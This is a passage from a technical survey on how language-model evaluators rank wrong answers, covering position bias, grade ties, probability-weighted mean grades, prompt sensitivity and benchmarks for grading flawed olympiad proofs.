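Ten answers form 120 triples, of which at most 40 can be cyclic. Suppose three answers form a cycle, each beating one of the other two, and all three beat the remaining seven, which have no cycles among themselves. The win counts are then 8, 8, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Only one triple is cyclic, so $T$ is 1 and $\zeta$ is 0.975. Random verdicts would give a $\zeta$ of about 0.25.

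A ranking can have a high coefficient and still be wrong. If an evaluator always picks the answer shown first, and the program always orders each pair by the same fixed list, the verdicts will reproduce that list with no cycles. A ranking can also be consistent within one run but change in the next. Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models compare pairs of patients or homeless households and decide which should get priority, using a random 40% of the possible pairs in each run. Llama 3 8B had the highest coefficient on all four datasets, but Qwen2.5-7B's rankings changed least from run to run.

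Removing unstable verdicts eliminates most cycles, so it is the first remedy. Among the triples in Zarei and colleagues' data whose three verdicts all stayed the same after the answers were swapped, at most 1.7% were cyclic, although as few as 117 of 800 triples met that condition. If a cycle remains, it is reasonable to treat its members as tied, or to leave the pairs among them out of a training set. Win counts and the Bradley–Terry model will still rank them, but the order within the cycle may mean little.

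### Signs of failure

A survival rate below 50% is a clear warning, because random choices would average 50%. Another warning is one position winning much more often than the other. When an evaluator sees every pair in both orders, each consistent verdict gives each position one win, so any imbalance must come from flips. In Guan and Du's tests, GPT-5-mini chose the first of two GPT-5.2 solutions only 32% to 36% of the time, but chose the first 68% of the time when comparing Qwen3-8B's solutions to competition mathematics problems.

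An even split between the two positions doesn't rule out position bias, because flips towards the first position on some questions can offset flips towards the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first position on 17 of 29 questions, which is within the range of chance. But position had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions when each was tested separately.

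Replies that the program can't read should also be counted, separately from ties and flips. Shaik and colleagues got usable replies in both orders from Llama 3.1 8B on only 1,831 of 2,400 comparisons, compared with at least 2,380 for each of three Qwen3 models. Since 99.4% of Llama's replies did reach a verdict, most of the loss came from replies that broke the required format. A lenient program can do more damage than a strict one, for example by recording "Output 1" whenever it finds no verdict, which creates a first-position bias that the evaluator doesn't have.

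## Asking the model to score wrong answers

Instead of comparing two wrong answers directly, the evaluator can grade each one for correctness, and the answer with the higher grade ranks as less wrong:

$$f(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid q) = \operatorname{sgn}\big(s(a_1) - s(a_2)\big)$$

Here $s(a)$ is the grade the model gives answer $a$. Preferences based on grades can't form a cycle, and grading ten answers takes at most ten prompts, compared with 90 for pairwise prompting in both orders. But two answers often get the same grade, and the method then can't show which one the model prefers.

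Yao and colleagues give the evaluator the question and five answers in one prompt and ask for a whole-number grade for each answer. The prompt describes "a 5-point scale from 0 to 5", which has six grades. Before each grade, the evaluator must explain its reasoning in fewer than 100 words. The prompt defines only 0, the lowest correctness, and 5, the highest, so the evaluator has to decide what the grades in between mean. If it reserves 5 for correct answers, as seems natural, five grades remain for wrong ones.

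### How many answers to put in one prompt

Showing several answers together lets the evaluator compare them before grading, but a grade may then depend on the other answers in the prompt. In the routes example, a route of length 11 might get a 3 among routes of length 14 and 15, while a route of length 8 gets a 2 among routes of length 6 and 7. Comparing those two grades would give the wrong order. If ten wrong answers go into two prompts of five, 25 of the 45 pairwise verdicts compare grades from different prompts.

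Yao and colleagues tested four batch sizes by having GPT-4o grade Llama 3 8B's wrong answers on two tasks. The first three columns of numbers cover the 10% of pairs with the largest margins.

| Answers per prompt | Knowledge Crosswords | Shortest path | Average | Average on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.719 | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.383 |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.623 | 0.666 | 0.423 |
| 5 | 0.793 | 0.652 | 0.723 | 0.431 |
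| 10 | 0.804 | 0.634 | 0.719 | 0.352 |

The averages for one, five and ten answers per prompt are within 1.3 percentage points of each other. Even if each average came from 1,000 independent pairs, its 95% error bar would be about ±2.8 points. Two answers did worst, 5.7 points below five, and there is no obvious reason why two should be worse than both one and five.

Scoring answers in large batches worked better for the crosswords but worse for the routes. Perhaps the model benefits from seeing several sets of names side by side, whereas it has to add up each route separately and has more chances to make mistakes in a long reply. With only two tasks, this explanation is a guess.

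Yao and colleagues used five answers per prompt in their main experiments because that setting scored best in this comparison, and the figures 0.793 and 0.652 reappear in their main results. Choosing a setting on the same data used to report results tends to overstate a method's performance, though not by much when the settings score so similarly. A better reason to choose five is that it reduces the number of prompts from ten to two.

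The figures for all pairs are much lower, probably because ties count as errors. On the shortest-path task with ten answers per prompt, accuracy doubled from 0.299 on all pairs to 0.598 on the half with the largest margins, which suggests that at least half of the pairs tied.

### Why grades tie so often

Suppose the evaluator gives grade $k$ to a share $p_k$ of the wrong answers. Two answers picked at random then tie with probability

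$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_k p_k^2$$

With six equally common grades, this is 17%. But if half the answers get a 1, 30% get a 2, 10% get a 0, and 10% get a 3, it is 36%.

Real evaluators often tie even more. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 open models grade two answers to each of 5,000 prompts, one of which GPT-4 had judged better. The models graded each answer separately. Their agreement with GPT-4, with and without credit for ties, implies that they tied on 43% to 69% of pairs on a scale from 1 to 5, and on 23% to 48% on a scale from 1 to 10.

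The grades bunched near the top. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, a model trained to judge answers, gave even the worse answers an average of between 7 and 8 out of 10. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most answers look strong when a model grades them in isolation. Grades for wrong answers could bunch at either end, because an evaluator may miss the errors and give them all high grades, or detect that they are all wrong and give them all a 0 or a 1.

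GPT-4o's scores for the crosswords show some sign of bunching at the low end. When it graded pairs of wrong answers, its accuracy was 0.575 if one answer filled two blanks correctly and the other none, 0.481 for two blanks against one, and 0.339 for one against none. Ties probably account for much of the last figure, but not all. GPT-4o could hardly tell one correct blank from none even in the tenth of those pairs with the largest margins, where its accuracy was 0.529.

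A finer scale doesn't necessarily reduce ties. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that GPT-4o's most likely grades tied for 17% of pairs on a 1 to 9 scale and 20% on a 1 to 99 scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, ties fell only from 35% to 24%. Presumably the models mostly use a few of the available numbers.

### Weighting each grade by its probability

A written grade hides how close the evaluator came to writing a different one. At the point where it writes the grade, the model has a probability for every number on the scale. One can use all of these by computing the mean grade:

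$$\bar s(a) = \sum_k k \, p(k \mid q, a)$$

The probabilities of the grades should first be rescaled so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the evaluator gives one wrong answer a grade of 2 with probability 0.6 and a grade of 3 with probability 0.4. Its mean grade is 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.4. Another wrong answer gets a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 2 with probability 0.9, for a mean of 1.9. The most likely grade is 2 for both, so their written grades would tie, but the first answer ranks higher by mean grade.

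A hybrid method combines prompting with reading probabilities. The evaluator still judges the answer, but the program reads the probability of each possible grade instead of the grade the evaluator writes. Long answers and rare names don't automatically lower the score, as they can with NLL. Yao and colleagues didn't include this hybrid in the five methods they compared.

It also requires the company that runs the model to expose fewer output probabilities. Even the five alternatives per token that GPT-5.2 can return would cover most of a six-grade scale. If a service returns only text, one can ask for the grade repeatedly and average the replies. For the two answers above, averaging 16 grades each would nearly always give the same order as the exact means.

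*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* has the most thorough test of the mean. The evaluators were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which was trained to judge. They graded each answer alone from 1 to 9, graded two answers in one prompt, or chose between two answers, each with and without first writing a brief explanation. The test used 2,985 pairs from the four sections of RewardBench and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human judges agreed. The mean was more accurate than the most likely judgement in 92 of the 120 combinations of evaluator, method and dataset.

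The table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the models graded each answer alone. Ties got half credit.

| Evaluator | Most likely grade, with explanation | Most likely grade, without | Mean grade, with explanation | Mean grade, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
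| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Most of the mean's advantage comes from ties. On pairs where the most likely grades differed, both methods had similar accuracy. On pairs where those grades tied, the mean still picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The mean grade worked best when the model gave its grade immediately, without explaining it first. Across the four evaluators, leaving out the explanation raised the mean grade's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, but the most likely grade's accuracy by only 1.4. When the models graded answers one at a time or in pairs, the mean was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases.

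This is probably because an explanation commits the model to one line of argument, which makes the grade that follows almost certain. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's grades for a single answer averaged about 0.8 on the nine-grade scale without an explanation and about 0.3 with one, so explanations left less information to gain from taking the mean.

Someone who needs whole-number grades can round the mean on a fine scale. On the scale from 1 to 99, rounding produced ties on only 3% of pairs for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Another variant subtracts a penalty from the mean if the model gives some probability to much lower grades. The penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench by about half a point for both models.

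Most of these pairs compare a good answer with a worse one, not two wrong answers. Yao and colleagues ask for an explanation and use the written grade, so the results suggest that their method discards useful information. But an evaluator may need to write out the road lengths to tell which of two wrong routes is shorter. Dropping the explanation did raise the mean's accuracy from 70.2% to 81.9% for Llama 3.1 8B on RewardBench's reasoning section, but a right solution may be easier to recognise without written reasoning than the better of two wrong ones. The experiments also used brief explanations, so they don't show what happens with models that reason at length.

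### Averaging pairwise verdicts

The same approach works when the evaluator chooses between two answers. Suppose it picks answer A with probability 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The written verdicts contradict each other, so the order-consistency filter discards the pair. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.65 for A, which makes A the winner.

For Llama 3.1 8B, with explanations and the option of a tie, averaging the probabilities from the two orders raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. The lower figures come from taking the most likely verdict in each order and then combining the two, with half credit for a tie. The two methods differ only when the verdicts disagree, so the improvement means that the probabilities behind contradictory verdicts contain useful information. Averaging might therefore recover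 some of the pairs that Yao and colleagues' filter discards. However, the information may often be slight, since Yu and colleagues' models were usually almost certain of both contradictory verdicts.

Explanations helped the smaller models choose between answers, even though they often hurt grading. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench, using averaged probabilities, was 74.2% with an explanation and 68.6% without. Prometheus dropped from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when it had to choose without explaining. Choosing may be harder than grading because the model has to consider two answers at once, so a small model gains more from working through them first.

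The better method depends on the evaluator. GPT-4o did best on RewardBench when it chose between answers without giving an explanation, scoring 90.5%, compared with 88.0% when it graded them separately. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it graded answers separately without giving an explanation, scoring 79.3%.

GPT-4o could also rank a whole list in one reply. On MT-Bench, this put 86.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 83.2% for mean grades. Asking it to compare every pair before giving the list lowered the accuracy to 83.7%. Ranking ten wrong answers directly would take little compute, but of the list methods tested, direct ranking was the most sensitive to the order in which the answers appeared.

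### Other signals inside the evaluator

Girrbach and colleagues also tested mean grades, using ten sets of pairs and breaking ties between written grades at random. Average accuracy rose from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 78% to 82% for Selene-1. But it fell from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B, and the method failed completely for Prometheus, which didn't follow the prompt.

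Their formula, as printed, may make such failures worse because it doesn't rescale the probabilities. If a model puts only half its probability on grades, an answer with a mean grade of 8 gets a score of 4, and could rank below an answer with a mean grade of 5 and nearly all its probability on grades. One should therefore check the total probability on the grades before trusting the mean.

Another method is to ask the model whether an answer is good and use the probability of "yes" as the answer's score. Average accuracy was 74% to 78% for the four models other than Prometheus. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. For wrong answers, nearly all should be close to 0. An answer with a probability of 0.004 still ranks above one with 0.001, but it is unclear whether such a small difference means anything.

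A third method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the point where it would write a grade. For Qwen3 14B, the probe's average accuracy was 78%, so the internal activity evidently contained information about quality that the grade probabilities didn't reflect. Training the probe requires pairs of answers in which the better one is known. Girrbach and colleagues obtained some without human labels by assuming that a strong model's answers are better than a weak model's. One could pair wrong answers the same way, but a strong model's mistakes aren't necessarily less wrong than a weak model's.

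In their test closest to ranking a set of wrong answers, Girrbach and colleagues compared each evaluator's ranking with one from GPT-5 mini, using 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rank correlation was 0.30 with written grades from 1 to 10 and 0.45 with mean grades. Using mean grades instead of written ones also raised the correlation for Selene-1, from 0.40 to 0.48, but lowered it for Qwen3 14B, from 0.40 to −0.15, so Qwen's mean grades tended slightly towards the reverse of GPT-5 mini's order.

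### Grades that change with the prompt

Scales from 1 to 5 and from 3 to 7 both have five grades, so an evaluator should rank answers the same way on either. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) tested this on 1,600 summaries of news articles that people had marked for coherence. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' grades and the human marks.

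| Scale | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.384 | 0.452 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.309 | 0.468 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.257 | 0.313 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.426 | 0.336 |

The scale from 3 to 7 was the best of the four for Llama but one of the two worst for Qwen. One cause is that models overuse particular numbers, which produces ties as well as errors. On the scale from 2 to 6, Llama models tended to write 4, and the smaller Qwen models tended to write 2.

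Models in the same family often share a favourite number, which suggests a correction. Fujinuma takes the log-probability that a large model gives each grade and subtracts a multiple of the log-probability from a small model in the same family:

$$\log p_{\text{large}}(k) - \lambda \log p_{\text{small}}(k)$$

If both models favour 4 regardless of the summary, the subtraction removes some of that bias. Averaged over the four scales, the correlation rose from 0.344 to 0.375 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen2.5 14B. The correction requires open weights, and choosing $\lambda$ requires some marked examples. Trying several scales on a small set of questions with known answers would be simpler.

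Other details of the prompt also affect the grades. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) altered a grading prompt while keeping the answers the same. At temperature 0, reversing the list of grade descriptions to run from 5 down to 1 changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's grades, depending on the dataset, and 32% to 46% of Qwen3 8B's. Replacing the numbers with the letters A to E changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's grades.

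Adding a reference answer labelled with a grade of 5 changed about 46% of GPT-4o's grades. Li and colleagues count this as a bias, but a good reference answer also gives the evaluator information about the question, so some of the changes may be improvements.

These changes wouldn't affect the ranking if every grade moved by the same amount. But if a quarter of the answers move by one grade and the rest stay the same, many close pairs will become tied or stop being tied. It therefore makes sense to use exactly the same prompt for every answer to a question, and perhaps to average the grades from several versions of that prompt.

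### Marks for imperfect proofs

Competition mathematics is a good test of grading because examiners mark proofs from 0 to 7 and give partial credit to failed ones. But most collections of marked proofs also include correct proofs. An evaluator that recognises these can agree well with the examiners overall, even if it ranks the failed proofs poorly.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs in four classes of roughly equal size: correct (7 marks), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) and incorrect (0). The evaluator is given the problem and the proof, but no reference solution or marking scheme. OpenAI's o3 chose the right class most often, 54.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad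 scored 50.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.3%.

Deep Think had the smallest average error, 18.4%, or about 1.3 marks if the percentage refers to the seven-mark scale. Even a perfect grader would have an error of 3.9%, because the test converts each class to a single mark.

These results include the correct proofs, so the overall figure doesn't determine how accurate o3 was on the flawed ones. That accuracy could be anywhere from about 39%, if o3 recognised every correct proof, to about 72%, if it recognised none. Guessing among the three classes would give 33%.

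A second test by Luong and colleagues suggests that flawed proofs are the hard ones to grade. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines and had it mark 840 proofs by 14 models. It most often confused incorrect proofs with partial ones, a distinction that is essential for ranking wrong answers. Yet its average marks for each model correlated with the human averages at 0.96 for the basic problems and 0.93 for the advanced ones. Averaging over 30 problems cancels many errors on individual proofs, so a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable when comparing two proofs of the same problem.

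*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* compares six evaluators on ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs of 145 competition problems. The proofs came from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and five experts marked them. Where two or more experts marked the same proof, they agreed to within one mark 87.5% of the time. The table gives each evaluator's average error in marks and its rank correlation with the experts (Kendall's τ), first when the evaluator was given a reference solution and marking scheme, then when it was given neither.

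| Evaluator | Error, with both | Error, with neither | τ, with both | τ, with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.68 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.71 | 0.532 | 0.404 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 2.11 | 0.529 | 0.319 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 | 2.84 | 0.429 | 0.102 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.91 | 0.476 | 0.430 |
| GPT-4o | 2.20 | 3.00 | 0.479 | 0.208 |

With both aids, GPT-4o's average error was more than twice o3's, but its rank correlation was nearly as high. GPT-4o gave 1.8 marks too many on average, but this doesn't seem to have made its ranking much worse.

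The figures without either aid are more relevant to questions nobody has answered. Without the aids, all six evaluators gave marks that were too high, by an average of 0.9 to 2.6 marks, and their rankings became less accurate. DeepSeek-R1's ranking had almost no relation to the experts'.

ProofBench also mixes flawed and correct proofs, and the table covers them together. But most of the proofs were flawed, since even the best of the three models got 6 or 7 marks on fewer than 30% of the problems.

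Finer grades helped in choosing among attempts. The best evaluator, which combined several runs of the same model, picked one of 16 proofs for each problem, and its choices averaged 4.14 marks. An evaluator that only judged proofs right or wrong averaged 2.48, and a human choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Grading also did better than a pairwise knockout tournament. Part of its advantage over right-or-wrong judgements probably comes from problems with no correct attempt, where those judgements give no basis for choosing among the wrong proofs.

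The test closest to one with flawed proofs only is from October 2026. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors designed to lose particular marks. This gave 48 proofs, most if not all of them flawed. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

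Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of proofs that the human gave mark $i$ and the model gave mark $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the marks were unrelated. The formula gives 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated marks. Because it squares the differences, an error of four marks counts 16 times as much as an error of one.

Two human experts agreed with a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and agreed to within one mark on 85%. All 14 models in the main comparison stayed below 0.70, a common minimum for automated marking in education, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. Without this material, the best model reached 0.53. A few smaller models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, agreed better with the humans without it, apparently because they couldn't follow the reference solution.

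Ospanov and colleagues give more detailed results for four models, using the reference material and a majority vote over 16 attempts. The error is the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| Model | Kappa | Error in marks | Average excess in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 2.13 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 2.50 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 1.81 |
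| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 3.05 | 2.15 |

Three of the four models scored the proofs too generously. A damaged solution still reads much like the official one, so the models may have missed errors that would stand out in a clumsier proof. A model's own failed attempts contain different errors, which could be easier or harder to find. Kappa also falls when a model scores proofs too high but keeps them in the right order, so a model with a low kappa might still rank flawed proofs well. With only 48 proofs, the differences between models are uncertain.

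Taking the majority grade from 16 attempts raised kappa by only about 5% over a single attempt. It did slightly better than averaging the 16 grades, but the averages were rounded to whole marks, which removes the small differences that make a mean useful for ranking. The attempts were also nearly identical because the researchers used a temperature of 0.1.

The paper's own method, MABGrader, helped more. The model first writes an argument for each of the eight possible marks. It then repeatedly picks an argument and rates how fair it is, returning more often to highly rated arguments while still trying the others. Kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5 27B, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model needs a reference solution to write and rate the arguments, so the method can't grade attempts at an unsolved problem.

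## How the methods compare across tasks and models

Yao and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to have run all five methods on the same wrong answers. Their best overall accuracy, 0.709, came from having GPT-4o score the answers and keeping only the tenth of pairs whose scores differed most. The table gives overall accuracy for their three main evaluators and for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral 7B, which they tested only with prompts.

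| Method and pairs counted | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored, all pairs | 0.393 | 0.335 | 0.400 | 0.428 | 0.420 | 0.366 |
| Scored, M50 | 0.641 | 0.547 | 0.546 | 0.581 | 0.567 | 0.549 |
| Scored, M10 | 0.709 | 0.590 | 0.558 | 0.633 | 0.599 | 0.565 |
| Pairwise, all pairs | 0.562 | 0.494 | 0.496 | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.482 |
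| Pairwise, filtered | 0.624 | 0.536 | 0.533 | 0.557 | 0.529 | 0.514 |
| Logit-based, all pairs | 0.526* | 0.504* | 0.519 | – | – | – |
| Logit-based, M50 | 0.544* | 0.507* | 0.532 | – | – | – |
| Logit-based, M10 | 0.574* | 0.505* | 0.582 | – | – | – |

\* Only on answers the model wrote itself.

For the three main evaluators, the averages are 0.619 for scored prompting at M10, 0.564 for filtered pairwise prompting and 0.554 for the logit-based method at M10. The paper's table gives 0.566 for answer frequency, which would put it second, although that average leaves out biographies. The paper's text instead gives 0.566 for the logit-based method and 0.554 for frequency, so the authors probably swapped the two figures. Their conference poster ranks the methods in the order scored, pairwise, logit-based, frequency.

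### How coverage and weighting change the ranking

Scored prompting's lead shrinks when the methods keep similar shares of the pairs. GPT-4o's 0.709 with scoring covers 10% of the pairs, while its 0.624 with filtered pairwise prompting covers about 60%. When scoring keeps half the pairs (M50), GPT-4o gets 0.641, a lead of 1.7 percentage points. All six evaluators did better with scoring at M50 than with filtered pairwise prompting, by 1.1 to 3.8 points. Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 also kept far more pairs at M50, because the order-consistency filter discarded most of their pairwise verdicts.

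When every pair counts, GPT-4o's scoring accuracy falls to 0.393, below chance, because ties count as wrong. The top half of the pairs contributes 0.641 ÷ 2 = 0.32 of this, so the bottom half contributes only 0.07, an accuracy of about 0.15 on that half. If the top half had no ties and 55% of the untied verdicts in the bottom half were right, then about 37% of all pairs tied. Breaking these ties at random would raise GPT-4o's accuracy to about 0.58, close to the 0.562 it got by choosing between the answers without a filter.

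The overall figures also depend on how many pairs each task contributes. With Llama 3 8B as evaluator, the logit-based method beats scoring overall at M10, by 0.582 to 0.558, but it leads in only three of the twelve combinations of task and generator: Llama 3 8B's biographies, GPT-3.5's biographies and GPT-4o's routes. If all twelve combinations count equally, scoring leads by 0.600 to 0.510. Biographies probably carry a lot of weight in the overall figure because nearly all of them count as wrong. For ranking wrong routes or wrong quiz answers, the result on the most similar task is therefore a better guide than the overall figure.

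### Four tasks, four patterns

The next table averages the results for answers by Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. It leaves out GPT-4o's answers, which produced different results.

| Task | GPT-4o, scored, M10 | GPT-4o, scored, M50 | GPT-4o, pairwise, filtered | Llama 3 8B, scored, M10 | Llama 3 8B, logit-based, M10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 0.814 | 0.763 | 0.702 | 0.678 | 0.565 |
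| Biographies | 0.725 | 0.634 | 0.613 | 0.518 | 0.659 |
| COM2 | 0.623 | 0.581 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.464 |
| Shortest path | 0.668 | 0.633 | 0.632 | 0.552 | 0.478 |

Scored prompting leads most clearly on Knowledge Crosswords. GPT-4o did better with scored prompting than with pairwise prompting even at M50, and Llama 3 8B did much better with scored prompting than with its own probabilities. Each answer in this task is a set of three names, so an evaluator that can check one of the facts can give partial credit for it.

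Llama 3 8B's probabilities ranked biographies more accurately than GPT-4o's filtered pairwise verdicts did, although GPT-4o is a much stronger model. This may be because invented dates and names are improbable strings, so a text with many of them gets a higher NLL. But Llama's probabilities were less accurate on GPT-4o's biographies, scoring only 0.444.

The two kinds of prompt also gave opposite results on GPT-4o's biographies. All six evaluators scored below 0.5 with filtered pairwise prompting (0.365 to 0.490) and above it with scoring at M10 (0.546 to 0.632). The correctness proxy, FActScore, may explain part of this, though nobody has tested that explanation. FActScore favours texts that say less, and where GPT-4o's biographies differed most in length, the longer one had the better FActScore only 41% of the time. An evaluator choosing between two biographies may instead prefer the more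 detailed one.

COM2 results depended more on the generator than on the evaluator. No evaluator scored above 0.573 at M10 on Llama 3 8B's answers, while all six scored between 0.626 and 0.756 on GPT-3.5's answers to the same kind of question. This may be because the Vera model, used here as the proxy, is less reliable on the options that Llama 3 8B tended to choose.

On shortest-path questions, GPT-4o did equally well with scoring at M50 and with filtered pairwise prompting. Simply counting how often each answer appeared worked just as well in one case: for GPT-3.5's routes, answer frequency scored 0.695 at M10, compared with 0.684 for GPT-4o's grades. Llama 3 8B's probabilities were erratic on this task, scoring 0.427 for GPT-3.5's routes and 0.630 for GPT-4o's.

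### Probabilities and grades on a model's own answers

GPT-4o's 0.709 for scoring covers answers by three generators, while its 0.574 for probabilities covers only its own answers, so comparing them would be misleading. The table compares the two methods on the same answers, those that each model wrote itself. All figures are for M10.

| Task | Llama 3 8B, logit-based | Llama 3 8B, scored | GPT-3.5, logit-based | GPT-3.5, scored | GPT-4o, logit-based | GPT-4o, scored |
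|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 0.559 | 0.654 | 0.541 | 0.583 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Biographies | 0.669 | 0.551 | 0.538 | 0.550 | 0.584 | 0.586 |
| COM2 | 0.432 | 0.458 | 0.570 | 0.718 | 0.507 | 0.520 |
| Shortest path | 0.528 | 0.579 | 0.430 | 0.575 | 0.591 | 0.578 |

GPT-4o's two figures for Knowledge Crosswords come from about ten pairs each, so they are best ignored. On the other three tasks, its probabilities and its grades of its own answers both average 0.561 at M10. At M50, the grades have the higher average, 0.580 to 0.532, because they did better on COM2 and on routes.

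GPT-3.5's grades beat its probabilities on all four tasks, and Llama 3 8B's did so on every task except biographies, so the evidence favours grades for these two weaker models. For GPT-4o, the better method depends on how many pairs one keeps.

### Harder tasks

Yao and colleagues also compared the methods on their harder set of chess puzzles and network problems. Some of the network problems involve matching, such as assigning as many applicants as possible to jobs they want. When the evaluators answered the questions themselves, they got 20.4% of the network problems right. They picked the best of four chess moves 46.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

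| Evaluator | Pairwise, filtered | Scored, M10 | Logit-based, M10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.545 | 0.557 | 0.530 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.642 | 0.553 | 0.498* |
| GPT-4o | 0.568 | 0.541 | 0.617* |
| Published average | 0.585 | 0.550 | 0.546 |

\* Only on answers the model wrote itself.

Filtered pairwise prompting has the best average here, and Yao and colleagues suggest that it may suit hard tasks better. But most of its lead comes from GPT-3.5, whose figure is doubtful. The filter rejects most of GPT-3.5's verdicts, so its accuracies probably rest on very few pairs. Its 0.882 on GPT-4o's network answers is what 15 correct verdicts out of 17 would give, and its 0.231 on Llama 3 8B's shortest-path answers in the main test could come from 3 out of 13. Yet GPT-3.5 scored 0.802 on Llama's answers to the full set of network problems, which includes shortest-path problems, so a real gap that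 large is unlikely. Without GPT-3.5, pairwise prompting leads scoring by less than one percentage point.

The logit-based figures for GPT-4o have a different problem. Its overall accuracy on all pairs is 0.564, which is higher than both of the results it averages, 0.546 for networks and 0.525 for chess. The same is true at M50, where the overall figure is 0.594 and the components are 0.577 and 0.532. A weighted average can't exceed both of its components, so at least one number in each set must be wrong. The chess figures are probably the wrong ones, because they are identical to Llama 3 8B's at all three margins (0.525, 0.532 and 0.525), which suggests that someone copied them from one row to the other. If so, GPT-4o's probabilities may have been more accurate on chess than the table shows.

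Scoring lost the most on the harder set. GPT-4o's accuracy at M10 fell from 0.709 to 0.541, and its accuracy at M50 was about the same, at 0.546. A big margin between two of its grades, which on the main tasks meant that their order was probably right, was therefore almost no help in picking out correctly ordered pairs. This is a serious limitation because hard questions are the most likely to lack an answer key.

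On chess, GPT-4o did little better than guessing with any prompted method. Its filtered pairwise verdicts were right on 51% to 52% of pairs, whichever model chose the moves. This may be partly because the wrong moves differed little in win rate.

More recent evidence also suggests that evaluators become less reliable on questions that are hard for the generator. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) had models rank sets of candidate answers and measured how often a correct candidate ranked above an incorrect one. The more often the generator answered a question correctly, the better the evaluator ranked its answers. With Mimo v2.5 as the evaluator, the generator's share of correct answers accounted for about 92% of the variation in ranking accuracy, whether or not the model reasoned before ranking. The relationship remained when every set had the same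 ratio of correct to incorrect candidates, so a shortage of correct candidates can't fully explain the relationship. Wrong answers apparently look more like right ones on hard questions. The study compares right answers with wrong ones, but an evaluator that fails at this seems unlikely to rank the wrong ones well.

### How far apart the wrong answers are

On Knowledge Crosswords, large differences in wrongness were easier to detect than small ones, as one would expect. Yao and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by how many of the three blanks each answer filled correctly. They report an average accuracy of 0.696 for a difference of three blanks, 0.636 for two and 0.518 for one. These averages include pairs in which one answer is correct, and a difference of three blanks is possible only in such pairs. Among pairs of wrong answers, the average is 0.607 for a difference of two blanks and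 0.51 for a difference of one.

Those averages combine all three margins, so ties lower them. At M10, the results for pairs of wrong answers are as follows:

| Evaluator and method | Two blanks against none | Two against one | One against none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scored | 0.829 | 0.867 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3 8B, scored | 0.714 | 0.667 | 0.645 |
| GPT-3.5, scored | 0.670 | 0.585 | 0.434 |
| Each model's probabilities for its own answers | 0.625 | 0.464 | 0.629 |

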